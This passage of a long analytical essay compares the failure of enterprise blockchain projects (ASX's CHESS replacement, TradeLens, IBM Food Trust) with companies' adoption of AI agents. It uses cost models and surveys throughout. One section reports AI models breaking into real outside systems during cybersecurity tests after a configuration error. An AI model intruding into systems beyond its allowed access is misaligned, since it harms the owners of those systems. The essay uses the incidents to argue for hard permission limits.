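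The case shows that company announcements can mislead forecasters. An outsider who checked ASX's dates in November 2021 would have seen the test environment open on schedule, but would have had no way to learn about the red status. Disclosure might improve, since ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026) quotes the judge on the need to deter other listed companies from misleading announcements about major projects.

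### The conventional replacement

In November 2023 ASX chose an existing product from Tata Consultancy Services, with Accenture, which had reviewed the earlier system in 2022, as delivery partner. Markets Media's *ASX announces plan for Release 2 of CHESS project* reports that ASX split the work into two releases to reduce risk. The first, for clearing, went live on 20 April 2026. ASX's *CHESS Public Roadmap Update Report* schedules the second, for settlement and the register of who owns what, for 2029, which is eight years after the original date.

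The work remained expensive after ASX dropped the ledger. FX News Group's *ASX announces implementation plan for Release 2 of CHESS system* gives estimates of A$105–125 million for the first release and A$270–320 million for the second. Together, these are well over the amount ASX wrote off. ASX has also committed up to A$70 million to support brokers and other firms that have to change their systems again.

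ASX's troubles went beyond one piece of software. It had trading outages and settlement delays in the three years after the failed project, and ASIC ordered it to hold an extra A$150 million in capital, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (2026). The Business Times' *RBA says ASX clearing facilities still fall short in key areas* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Australia's central bank still found ASX's clearing and settlement operations short of its expectations in governance and risk management. So the ledger made a hard project harder, but any replacement for CHESS would have been slow and expensive. A forecaster who blames blockchain for the whole delay would be too optimistic about the next large system built without it.

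### Connecting an AI agent

A company can usually give an agent one task at a time, and the companies that report good results tend to have done that. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that the mining company Freeport-McMoRan looked for work that was high-volume, done largely by hand and based on data that agents handle well. In the formula's terms, it looked for a large *n* and a large *c*. It chose sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. In six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The chief information officer described the savings as significant but gave no figure, and the company plans to extend the system to other products.

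Other companies started too broadly. Salesforce, which also sells agents, cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few. "We chased too much all at once," its senior vice-president Andy White told Lazzaro. The technology services firm Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents, then decided the count was uninformative and began looking at whole business processes. Neither company gave up on agents, and neither seems to have lost nearly as much as ASX wrote off.

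These cases are a favorable sample because *Fortune* chose them from the companies ranked highest for their use of agents. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had less success. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice system was handling calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising, and the next month the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. The voice system worked well enough to go live, but the bank had misjudged how much work staff would still need to do.

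Old systems are less of an obstacle to agents than they were to shared ledgers. An agent can read a scanned invoice or a screen designed for a clerk, so a company may not have to convert its records first. Bad records are still an obstacle. If the warehouse never logged a delivery, an agent that finds no match for the invoice can't tell whether the cartons arrived. In an August 2026 Deloitte survey that Lazzaro cites, 74% of leaders expected companies to redesign nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years, but only 16% said they were prepared. Being prepared involves much more than clean data, but the gap suggests that most of the fixed cost is still to come.

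Much of the gain may also come from redesign. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues class 6% of respondents as "high performers", meaning those who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and describe its effect as significant. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how some work gets done, compared with a quarter of other respondents. The causation could partly run the other way, since companies that do well with AI have more reason to reorganise around it. But if redesign does produce the profit, adding an agent to an unchanged process keeps *F* low and may also keep the savings low.

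Checking the model's work is the other large cost, and it recurs with every use. *Our latest work* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of capabilities. A model can be useful without meeting that standard, but someone has to catch its mistakes. In the invoice example, moving from spot checks to full checks raised the break-even point from 50,000 invoices to 200,000.

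### Falling prices and rising bills

About 20% of respondents whose organisations use AI told McKinsey that running costs had limited that use. Most of these costs are for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that AI companies charge for. McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* reports that 93% of respondents to a separate survey had exceeded their AI budgets. Only 26% of organisations can track the cost of running AI at scale in real time, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026).

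Meanwhile, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) calculates the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on one exam of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and the decline slows to about fivefold a year after two years.

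The two findings fit together because companies don't keep buying the same performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured both trends in one set of price data from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, which is slower than Roodman and Bye's estimate. The cost of running the newest models on the same tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and produced far more text while reasoning. Scores on the science exam improved only about half as fast once the researchers held spending constant.

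Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month in model costs to process 100,000 invoices, or 10 cents each. A year later, after a 13-fold price decline, the same work to the same standard would cost about $770. But if the company switches to the newest model, which costs 30 cents per task, and gives its agents twice as many tasks, it will pay $60,000 a month. Its bill will have risen sixfold even though the price of the original level of performance fell by 92%.

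Michael Chui of McKinsey describes the same pattern among companies, whose token use has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen. He adds that AI has proved its value in the expensive uses, such as writing software. High performers were about three times as likely as others to say that cost had limited their use of coding agents. Of all respondents, 60% expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the next year. For most of them, running costs seem to limit how much they use AI rather than whether they use it.

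The limit should also ease for routine work. Matching invoices doesn't need a better model every year, so a company can keep the same standard while the price falls. In the invoice example, though, the model accounted for only 50 cents of the $2, so cutting that 13-fold lowers the break-even point only from 50,000 invoices to about 45,000. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Mira made a similar point and guessed that the cost of finished, checked work was falling much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, suggested that investors were paying for part of the price decline by covering AI companies' losses, in which case some of it could reverse.

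### Agents that write their own connections

An AI that can write software can also write the links between itself and a company's old systems. An engineer might once have spent weeks on a program that copies orders from a 1990s purchasing system into a modern one. A coding agent can read the old program, write the link and fix its own errors, perhaps in an afternoon. No earlier office technology, including blockchain, could do this. If programming makes up most of *F*, agents face a much lower barrier than blockchain did.

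Companies are already acting on the first part of this argument. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. The share was 41% among technology companies and 17% in the public and social sector. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 31% were using coding agents at scale. Replacing a small product is easier than connecting to a system like CHESS, but some companies do trust software that agents helped to write.

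How far this lowers the total depends on how much of *F* is programming. If $80,000 of the $200,000 in the invoice example pays for code, and agents make the code free, *F* falls to $120,000 and the break-even point falls from 50,000 invoices to 30,000. To lower it further, agents would have to cut the cost of testing, security approval and retraining. They can help with some of that, for instance by running thousands of old invoices through both systems and listing every difference, but a person still has to decide which differences matter and approve the switch.

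The ASX project suggests that the remainder can be large. Accenture judged the code to be of high quality and traced the main problems to the design and to requirements that ASX and Digital Asset understood differently. The October 2020 plan called for the code to be complete when the first test environment opened in November 2021, and for the launch to follow in April 2023. That left about seventeen of the plan's thirty months for testing, accrediting vendors' software and rehearsing the switch with the whole industry. Coding agents could have shortened the first thirteen months and would have helped when Digital Asset fell behind. They could also have helped brokers build their side of the connection, but they could not have helped them agree on a date.

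Companies remain responsible for their software's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company whose AI agent writes a faulty link to its payment system would probably be held responsible too. Its managers therefore have a reason to keep testing and approval slow, even when the agent can write the code in an afternoon.

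## Who controls a system shared by competitors

ASX could set a date and expect every broker to be ready, because brokers had no other way to settle their trades. Joining most other shared ledgers was optional. A shipping line's or bank's decision to join depended largely on how many others it expected to join and who would control the ledger.

### When joining pays

Suppose 300 firms trade with one another. Joining a shared ledger costs each firm $200,000 a year and saves it $2,000 a year in paperwork for every other member. If *n* other firms belong, joining pays when

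$2,000 × *n* > $200,000

which means when *n* is more than 100. A firm that joins 60 others saves $120,000 and ends up $80,000 worse off. If all 300 firms join, each saves 299 × $2,000, or $598,000, and comes out $398,000 ahead.

Economists call the threshold critical mass, and it leaves the ledger with two stable outcomes. If every firm expects few members, nobody joins, and if every firm expects most of the others to join, they all do, so either expectation proves correct. A ledger with exactly 101 members would break even, but this outcome is unstable because one departure would put all the remaining members at a loss and one arrival would put them all in profit. With the same firms and the same software, the ledger can therefore end up with no members or with 300.

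Who controls the ledger matters because it affects how many members each firm expects. A firm that gives each of the other 299 a 40% chance of joining expects about 120 members and savings of about $239,000, so it joins. Suppose it then learns that a competitor will own the ledger. Even if it trusts the owner completely, it may think that others won't. If it lowers the chance to 30%, it expects about 90 members and savings of about $179,000, so it stays out. If the others reason the same way, nobody joins. Ownership by a competitor can also raise the cost of joining. If a firm would pay $50,000 a year to keep its data away from the owner, its threshold rises from 100 members to 125.

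A founder can try to get past the threshold by covering each firm's first-year loss. If firms join one at a time, the first needs $200,000, the fifty-first needs $100,000 and the hundred-and-first needs nothing, for a total of about $10.1 million. *Blockchain Business Model in Container Shipping* (Lin, 2025) reports that Maersk and IBM did something similar with TradeLens. Firms that supplied data joined free, and only those that subscribed to the data paid.

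The model treats all members as equally valuable. In container shipping they are not, since a dozen carriers hold most of the data.

### TradeLens and the rival carriers

Maersk was the largest container line, with about 18% of the world's capacity, but most large shippers (the companies whose goods are in the containers) use several carriers, so a platform that covered only one would be of little use to them. Maersk and IBM announced their joint venture in January 2018. Ten months later, CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain* reported that only one outside carrier had joined, Pacific International Lines, which ranked 17th in the world. Marvin Erdly, who ran TradeLens at IBM, said, "Without that network, we don't have a product."

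The shipping analyst Lars Jensen told CoinDesk that large carriers had asked at a conference that April who would own the intellectual property, and the answer was Maersk and IBM. The two companies later relabelled the venture a "joint collaboration", but each kept full rights to the intellectual property. Carriers knew another arrangement was possible, because almost twenty years earlier they had founded INTTRA, a booking service that they owned jointly and equally and that sixty carriers were using.

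In November 2018 the Chinese state carrier COSCO announced a competitor to TradeLens, the Global Shipping Business Network (GSBN). Lin calculates that GSBN's five carriers had 32% of world capacity, against 20% for the carriers in TradeLens. Maersk and three competitors then set up the Digital Container Shipping Association, a non-profit body, to write common data standards. TradeLens created an advisory board and let large carriers run their own copies of the ledger.

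MSC and CMA CGM, two of the four largest carriers, joined TradeLens in May 2019, and Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express followed in July. Lin infers from the dates that Maersk used the standards body to persuade them to join, though nobody involved has confirmed it. An IBM vice president told CoinDesk that ownership "has not changed at all" (*IBM-Maersk Shipping Blockchain Gains Steam With 15 Carriers Now on Board*, 2019). But a Hapag-Lloyd spokesman said that IBM and Maersk had changed their approach enough for the major carriers to accept it, on terms he called commercially confidential.

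TradeLens now had carriers with 62% of world capacity. Lin found no further carrier that joined after mid-2019.

### Seventy million containers and few paying customers

Carriers still had to connect to TradeLens after they joined. MSC and CMA CGM finished in October 2020, 17 months after joining, while Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express took almost two years. When those last two finished, TradeLens had handled 42 million container shipments and about 20 million documents, according to Maersk's *Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express complete TradeLens integration* (2021). By the time it closed, it had handled 70 million containers and 36 million documents.

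TradeLens had handled 30 million containers by 15 October 2020, 42 million by 24 June 2021 and 70 million by 29 November 2022. Its traffic therefore rose slightly, from about 17 million containers a year in the first interval to 19 or 20 million in the second. Lin estimates that traffic peaked at 24 million in 2021 and fell by a third in 2022, but the fall is probably an artefact of how Lin divided the running totals between years.

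Even so, traffic rose far less than it would have if the four new carriers had put all their containers on the platform. Together they had more than twice Maersk's capacity, and Lin attributes nearly all the earlier traffic to Maersk, so traffic should have more than tripled.

Traffic on TradeLens was also not a measure of its revenue. An early plan set the price at $25 per container. At that price, TradeLens would have earned nearly $490 million a year if someone had paid for every container in the last year and a half. Lin found few publicly named shippers among its users, and most of those appeared in publicity material.

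*The closure of TradeLens*, an article in the port of Barcelona's online magazine PierNext, gives some reasons for the shutdown. Andrés Garrido, who runs a shipping software start-up, thought Maersk had never convinced shippers that better tracking was worth the extra money. Freight forwarders, the firms that arrange transport on a shipper's behalf, suspected Maersk wanted to cut them out. Javier Gallardo, director of Barcelona's port data exchange, said customers wanted tracking but not at that price, and that terminals got little in return for their data. Both men work on narrower alternatives, so they had some interest in finding TradeLens too ambitious, but TradeLens had few customers, which supports their view.

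TradeLens therefore needed enough carriers to supply the data and then enough shippers and forwarders to pay for it. It attracted the carriers but too few paying customers. On 29 November 2022 Maersk announced that the platform would go offline by the end of March 2023. The company described the technology as viable and blamed the closure on a lack of "full global industry collaboration", which it said had kept TradeLens from becoming commercially viable.

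### Whether control was the decisive cause

Maersk's explanation leaves open why the industry didn't collaborate. Najati interviewed twelve people from logistics, consulting and universities about TradeLens, after approaching about forty, for *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects* (2025). Using the political economist Elinor Ostrom's theory of how communities manage shared resources, Najati attributes the failure to weak commitment from the industry, poor governance, technical complexity, poor links to other systems and an unsuitable business model.

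Najati writes that governance "also played a role" in TradeLens's failure but doesn't rank the causes, so people who cite the study as proof that governance killed TradeLens overstate its findings. The interviewees also disagreed about what was wrong with the governance. One complained that TradeLens had no central authority to settle conflicts, while Najati blames a model that seemed too centralised. Both could be true if Maersk and IBM owned everything but could not settle disputes among members. Lin makes the stronger claim that the root cause was a conflict between private ownership by the largest competitor and the promise of a neutral platform.

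There is good evidence that concerns about who controlled TradeLens harmed it. They delayed recruitment by more than a year and helped to create GSBN. COSCO, Evergreen and three other Asian carriers with about 23% of world capacity never joined. In interviews recounted by Lin, members also described disputes after the large carriers joined. Some carriers already sold electronic shipping documents and resented a platform that offered the same service, and some objected to the high fees for a say in decisions.

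The timing is evidence against control being the decisive cause. Most of the large carriers joined without any change in ownership, and shippers still didn't pay. Lin thinks Chinese data policy kept COSCO away, so it might have refused a neutral Western platform too.

The law is another possible explanation. A bill of lading is a receipt that also lets whoever holds the original claim the goods. Where the law recognises only a paper original, a shipper who uses an electronic one still needs the paper and pays for both. The United Nations published a model law on such electronic documents in 2017, but Lin reports that only ten countries had adopted it by 2025. Singapore did so in 2021 and Britain in 2023, after TradeLens had closed.

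This probably held back the document service, but tracking a container needs no change in the law. GSBN faced the same laws and kept operating. The main group of ship insurers approved its electronic bill of lading in June 2022, according to Global Trade Review.

The lack of paying customers best explains why TradeLens closed. Disputes over control delayed it and narrowed its reach, and may have driven away some customers, but there is little sign that a neutral owner would have found enough shippers willing to pay.

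### Networks that their members owned

If ownership by a competitor was the main obstacle, networks owned jointly by their members should have done better. The table combines Lin's data with data from Putz and Pernul's *Comparing Successful DLT Consortia* (DLT stands for distributed ledger technology).

| Network | Purpose | Main owners or backers | Live from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TradeLens | Container shipping | Maersk and IBM | Late 2018 | Closure announced November 2022 |
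| we.trade | Trade finance | 12 European banks, later also IBM | October 2018 | Closed June 2022 |
| B3i | Reinsurance | 21 insurers | July 2019 | Insolvent July 2022 |
| Marco Polo | Trade finance | Banks including Commerzbank and BNP Paribas | 2019 | Called in liquidators February 2023 |
| Contour | Trade finance | Banks including HSBC | October 2020 | Closure announced October 2023 |
| Komgo | Trade finance | Banks including Citi and ING | 2018 | Still running, without a blockchain |
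| GSBN | Container shipping | Carriers and terminal operators | March 2021 | Still active in May 2025 |

we.trade, B3i and Contour were jointly owned, but all three ran out of money when their shareholders declined to provide more. Banks that had equal votes and no dominant competitor still didn't send enough business through the networks they owned.

In 2021, Putz and Pernul counted TradeLens, we.trade, B3i and Contour among nine successful consortia. Each had been live for at least six months, with at least seven organisations running a copy of the ledger. They reasoned that organisations would leave if they got no value. Four of the nine had closed or were closing by the end of 2023, so six months of participation was a poor sign of value. A bank may keep paying for a small project for years before checking what it earns.

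The five closures in the table aren't independent evidence against joint control. They all came within eighteen months, as interest rates rose and investors became reluctant to fund unprofitable projects, and IBM was involved in several of them. A forecaster who treats them as five separate failures of joint control is probably counting the effects of one bad funding period several times.

Komgo, the most instructive survivor, moved from a distributed ledger to an ordinary central database, as Putz and Pernul noted. Its members seem to have wanted a shared service and been willing to trust an operator to run it, the arrangement that a blockchain was supposed to replace.

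GSBN kept its blockchain, and used the same underlying software as TradeLens. Unlike TradeLens, it is a non-profit with equal votes, which supports Lin's view of control. But it also began with a few specific services, such as the paperwork for releasing cargo at a port, and Garrido believes the Chinese government promoted it to keep Chinese ports out of a Western system. With so many differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of ownership.

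### Control inside one company

The savings from an AI agent that processes one company's invoices don't depend on how many other companies use one, so a company can start using an agent even if it doubts that its competitors will.

A company that uses an AI agent still has to decide who controls it. The finance department may want the agent to pay small invoices without asking. Security staff may refuse to give it access to the payment system, and auditors may want a record of who approved each payment. These disputes can last for months, but the company's chief executive can settle them, whereas nobody could order COSCO to join TradeLens.

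Companies distrust outside suppliers of agent software, much as carriers distrusted Maersk. In a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, the median company ran three orchestration platforms, which coordinate agents. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, explains that companies don't fully trust any one vendor and want to set their own permissions. Using three vendors costs more, but each platform still works. A carrier that split its containers among three shared ledgers would lose much of the benefit, because some of its partners would always be on a different ledger.

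The controls have gaps. In the same survey, 21% of companies could not stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, while 56% can't measure the quality of the output. That makes audits difficult, because a log of what an agent did doesn't show whether it was right.

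Most companies deal with this by keeping a person in charge. Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reports a survey by Riverbed, which sells IT monitoring software, in which 90% of respondents planned to pursue "autonomous IT" and 77% required human approval. The two answers are compatible if "autonomous" means that the agent prepares a change and a person approves it.

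Requiring approval adds to the cost of using an agent. In the invoice example, full checks quadrupled the number of invoices needed to break even. A dispute over control inside a company therefore tends to make an agent less profitable, and a small company may find that the agent no longer saves money. Among carriers, a similar dispute could keep the system from starting.

Liability is also simpler inside one company, because competitors don't have to agree on rules first. If an agent pays a false invoice, the company that deployed it usually bears the loss and can try to recover some of it from the fraudster or the software supplier.

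### A 19-point drop in one month

Trust in agents may have fallen sharply in the summer of 2026. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents told VentureBeat that they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to within a year. In August the share was 56%, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026).

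The first suspicion should be sampling noise. VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, and 16% of them worked for organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% describes about 118 people. In a random sample of that size, luck typically moves the result by about 4.6 points. If the July sample was equally large, luck would typically produce a gap of about 6 points between the two months:

√(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 118 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 118) ≈ 0.061

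The actual gap is three times as large. Luck alone would produce one that big in roughly one pair of surveys in 500.

But neither sample was random. VentureBeat relied on separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the two groups could differ in ways this calculation doesn't account for. Plumb checks one such difference, the share of respondents with the final say on buying AI, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. That rise can't explain the fall, because these buyers were the more willing group in July, at 88%. If neither buyers nor the other respondents had changed their minds, the larger share of buyers would have raised the total to about 77%. But the figure among buyers themselves fell to 61%.

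In the same survey, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. Companies seldom adopt software that fast, so the August group probably differed from the July group in some way that VentureBeat didn't measure. The drop in trust is therefore likely to be partly real and partly due to a change in who answered. Until there is a third survey, a forecaster would do better to use the average of the two months, about 65%, than to assume that trust will keep falling.

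The question also mixes practice with plans. In August, 32% of these agent users already let agents make changes without human review, either all changes or only those they considered low-risk, and another 24% were working towards it. The 32% is the better measure of adoption, because plans were the weak part of the blockchain surveys and can shift within a month, which working systems rarely do.

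### After agents entered outside systems

Several incidents could have made companies more cautious. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases of its Claude models breaking into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

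The first disclosure came just before the August survey, which is consistent with a link but doesn't prove one. VentureBeat didn't establish why respondents had become more cautious, and Plumb points out that the survey took place before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for slower development of the most advanced AI. Many respondents also had reasons for caution from their own organisations' experience. Of those whose organisations test agents and other AI features before release, 61% reported that at least one had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the previous year.

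The incidents are more directly relevant to how companies set permissions. The models' instructions described a closed simulation, but the network let them connect to systems outside it. A company can write in an agent's instructions that it must never pay more than $10,000, or it can set the payment system to reject any larger payment from the agent's account. Only the second limit still holds if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions. Setting such limits is ordinary security work that a single company can do, so the incidents are more likely to delay the use of internal agents than to prevent it.

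### Agents that deal with other companies' agents

The old problem returns when an agent has to deal with another company's agent. Suppose a wholesaler's agent finds that only thirty-six of forty cartons arrived, and writes to the supplier's agent for a corrected bill. The supplier's agent offers a discount on the next order instead. Before either company can rely on the deal, they need answers to several questions:

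- How does each agent prove which company it acts for?
- How large a deal may it make without a person?
- Which record counts if the two companies remember the deal differently?
- Who pays if an agent misplaces a decimal point and accepts a price of $94 instead of $9.40?

Two firms that regularly do business together can write the answers into their existing contract, for instance by making deals between agents binding up to $5,000. If each firm has an 80% chance of following through, as in the earlier example, both will do so 64% of the time, compared with 80% for one firm acting alone and 33% for a group of five.

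An open market, where any company's agent can deal with any other's, needs common rules, and following them is worthwhile only if enough other companies do too. That critical mass should be easier to reach than it was for blockchain, because a company with an agent has already paid for it out of savings on its own work and only has to recover the extra cost of following the rules. If that cost is $20,000 a year and each additional member is worth $2,000, the threshold falls from 100 members to 10. But each member would probably be worth less than it was with blockchain, because an agent can already read a supplier's emails and scanned invoices without common rules. At $500 per member, the threshold is 40.

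Shipping offers some hope that competitors can agree on shared standards. Lin reports that within a month of its launch in April 2019, the Digital Container Shipping Association had nine member carriers with 74% of world capacity. They included Evergreen, Yang Ming and HMM, which never joined TradeLens. Competitors were more willing to agree on a data format than to put their data on a platform that one of them owned. AI companies seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Google published Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents, in April 2025 and handed it to the non-profit Linux Foundation two months later.

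The trade-finance networks had to write rulebooks to settle who pays for a mistake, because a message format doesn't cover that. The rules had some value even after a network failed. In September 2022 Contour, which closed the next year, announced that it was buying we.trade's rulebook and legal documents, according to a report in the digital library of the International Chamber of Commerce.

Agreeing on liability will probably be the slower half of the work, because every rule moves a loss from one company to another. Whoever writes the rules also gains some control over the market. If a large AI supplier or online marketplace wrote them and ran the system the agents used to trade, competing suppliers would have reason to ask what the carriers asked Maersk in April 2018. A forecaster should therefore give agents that work inside one company much better odds than blockchain consortia had,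 and expect trading between many companies' agents to come later, starting with pairs of firms that already have a contract.

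## Whether the technology has a use that pays

TradeLens signed up most of the large carriers but found few shippers willing to pay. The shippers may have had no task that a shared ledger did much better than a cheaper tool. Disputes over control don't explain their reluctance very well.

Businesspeople usually talk about a "killer use case" without defining the term. Strictly defined, it is a task for which the technology beats the next best option by enough to cover the cost of switching.

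### Compared with what

A company's next best option is often something other than what it does now. Suppose a retailer spends $1 million a year tracing food through paper records. A shared database would cut that to $300,000 a year and cost $300,000 to set up. A shared ledger would cut it to $280,000 a year and cost $500,000 to set up. The ledger would pay for itself in about eight months compared with paper, but it would take ten years to recover the extra $200,000 in setup costs compared with the database, because it would save only $20,000 more a year.

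Advocates of enterprise blockchain usually compared it with paper. The Barclays letter of credit took hours instead of days. In a Walmart test, the time needed to trace mangoes to their source fell from seven days to 2.2 seconds, according to *How Walmart brought unprecedented transparency to the food supply chain*. If an ordinary database could have traced them in ten seconds, the blockchain accounted for about eight seconds of the time saved, and the rest came from computerising the records.

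### Six questions about a box of mangoes

Computer scientists published tests for this problem early on. The best known is the flow chart in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, which Wüst and Gervais released at ETH Zurich in 2017. The reader answers up to six questions, and several of the answers lead to the advice not to use a blockchain. In the chart, a "writer" is anyone who can add entries, and a "trusted third party" is a body that all the writers accept as keeper of the records.

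| Question | Answer that rules out a blockchain | Mangoes on their way to a shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does anyone need to store data? | No | Yes: harvest dates, batch numbers, deliveries |
| 2. Is there more than one writer? | No | Yes: farms, packers, distributors, the retailer |
| 3. Can a trusted third party keep the records and always be online? | Yes | Very likely: the retailer, or a firm it hires |
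| 4. Are all the writers known? | Neither (if they are unknown, a public network fits) | Yes |
| 5. Do all the writers trust one another? | Yes | Doubtful |
| 6. Must the public be able to check the records? | Neither (the answer decides who may read them) | Perhaps |

For mangoes, the sequence ends at question 3. When Wüst and Gervais raised this point with Skuchain, which sold blockchain software for supply chains, the company acknowledged that a single source of truth would be enough for most features. An ordinary database run by Skuchain could therefore have met most of its customers' needs.

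If the farms and shops won't accept any keeper, they reach question 5, where Wüst and Gervais think both answers count against a blockchain. Someone in a warehouse has to record that the mangoes arrived in good condition. If the other members don't trust that person, the ledger may preserve a false entry. If they do, a database they can all write to is enough.

This argument is a little too simple, because a ledger would expose a supplier who made an honest entry in May and changed it in July, after customers had fallen ill. But signed copies of the supplier's log, sent to each customer every night, would expose the change more cheaply. *Do you need a Blockchain?* (Gerard, 2018), a reply arguing that even this test is too generous to blockchain, gives similar advice: "Just use a database", and distribute a log if you want one.

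The test also leaves out whether the participants want a trusted third party. *Do you need a blockchain in construction?* (2020) adds that question, since avoiding a middleman may matter more to them than speed. COSCO, for example, could have sent its data to Maersk and IBM but chose not to. With the extra question, more projects pass, including container shipping, but someone still has to pay to avoid the middleman.

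Official advice was equally discouraging. In June 2018 Anil John, who managed blockchain research at the US Department of Homeland Security, said 80 to 90 percent of proposed uses didn't require a blockchain, according to Route Fifty's *Before the blockchain* (2018). Yaga and colleagues reprinted the department's flow chart in their guide.

### Blockchain in name only

In the Cambridge study, Rauchs and colleagues reserved the term "multi-party consensus system" for a network in which separate organisations agree on the order of transactions without a central authority, and each can check the records and detect tampering. Only 3% of the 67 live networks met this definition, and another 20% were moving towards it. They called the other 77% the "blockchain meme". Some of these used signatures, hashes or free blockchain software, but one company could control the records.

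In 81% of the networks, a single leading organisation was in charge of governance. Most networks ran in a single cloud environment where one provider operated every member's computer, and in 69% of those cases the provider had also sold the software. Companies that could have run their own copy mostly chose not to. Two of we.trade's seven original banks planned to keep their computers on their own premises, but in the end every bank let IBM host them. The banks had accepted an always-online third party, and that answer to question 3 ends the sequence.

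Operators saw it differently. In a 2018 survey of 56 network operators, participants and users, a third believed that no alternative technology could deliver the same benefits, and only 16% knew of a better one. The rest were mostly unsure or still looking. Even if every operator of a network in the 3% and 20% groups had given the first answer, about 10% of respondents would have given it while running networks without the feature that sets a blockchain apart. This is only a rough check, because the survey and the network count cover different samples, but it suggests that some operators had not seriously considered a database.

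Among respondents who had dropped a project, 62% blamed a lack of tangible benefits, 38% blamed concerns about confidentiality, and 25% said the technology didn't suit the task. All the published percentages are consistent with a group of sixteen respondents, so the order of the reasons is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Rauchs and colleagues thought the 77% of networks that were not true blockchains would probably have more impact than those that were, because the fashion for blockchain led competitors to discuss common data standards they would otherwise have ignored. Komgo's survival on an ordinary database fits that view. A "successful blockchain project" can therefore be a success for shared data and give a forecaster almost no evidence about blockchain.

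### What became of IBM Food Trust

IBM's food-tracing network was the most promising candidate for a killer use case, because it had a large customer that could order its suppliers to join. The network was live in autumn 2018, with more than two million food products on its records, according to IBM's *Reimagining the Global Food Supply Through Blockchain*. Brigid McDermott, who ran the network, argued that each retailer used a different system because it feared exposing its data to competitors, so suppliers had to enter the same facts several times. She also said that nobody would join without a positive return.

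IBM tried to keep the price of joining low. Suppliers could contribute data for free, and companies that wanted to use it paid from $100 a month, according to CIO Africa's *IBM elevates blockchain for transparent food ecosystem*. The news site Trellis reported that in September 2018 Walmart told its direct suppliers of leafy greens to start uploading data by the end of January 2019, and gave those who bought from other farms until September 2019 to bring those farms in. More than fifty companies had signed up, according to IBM's *Food Transparency and Traceability* (2019).

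Then growth stalled. By the end of 2022 Walmart had added only one more item to the platform in four years, and many small farms had struggled to join, according to PYMNTS. The article describes slow growth rather than a shutdown, although its headline put the platform "on ice". Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a former IBM executive, listed the system that January among projects that were still running.

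In November 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration created something close to an experiment when it issued a rule requiring companies that handle certain foods to keep and share tracing records from January 2026. PYMNTS called it an "almost too-perfect use case" for blockchain. IBM and the software company iFoodDS offered a compliance product through Food Trust, according to Food Logistics' *IBM, iFoodDS Launch New Solution to Address FSMA 204 Food Traceability Rule*.

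Walmart went further than the rule by demanding tracing data for all food, but it asked for the data in older ways. Its *Food Traceability* instructions require suppliers to put standard barcodes on cases and pallets and to send an electronic notice of each shipment. Suppliers can send the notice through a standard software connection or through electronic data interchange, which companies have used for decades to exchange business documents. The instructions don't mention a blockchain. The requirement took effect for all food and drink suppliers on 1 August 2025, and Walmart kept it even after the regulator proposed delaying its own deadline by 30 months. On 14 May 2025, IBM stopped selling the software suite that companies used to share data through Food Trust, though existing customers may have kept their service.

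So food tracing turned out to be worth paying for, and Walmart could get it without a shared ledger. When Walmart finally needed tracing records for everything it sold, blockchain had been available to it for years, and it chose barcodes and shipping notices. A common format also solves much of the problem McDermott described, because a supplier can send the same message to every customer. Walmart's choice is strong evidence against the popular defence that enterprise blockchain only needed more time. Wladawsky-Berger made a version of this defence, pointing out that factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric power.

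HFS Research disputed the verdict in *Enterprise Blockchain is Not Dead*, written almost two years into the generative AI boom. The report put Walmart and IBM first on a list of ten successes and again cited the 2.2-second trace time. The firm also reported that the vast majority of enterprises still using blockchain planned to spend more on it, but that group excluded companies that had given up on the technology.

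### Dollars on public blockchains

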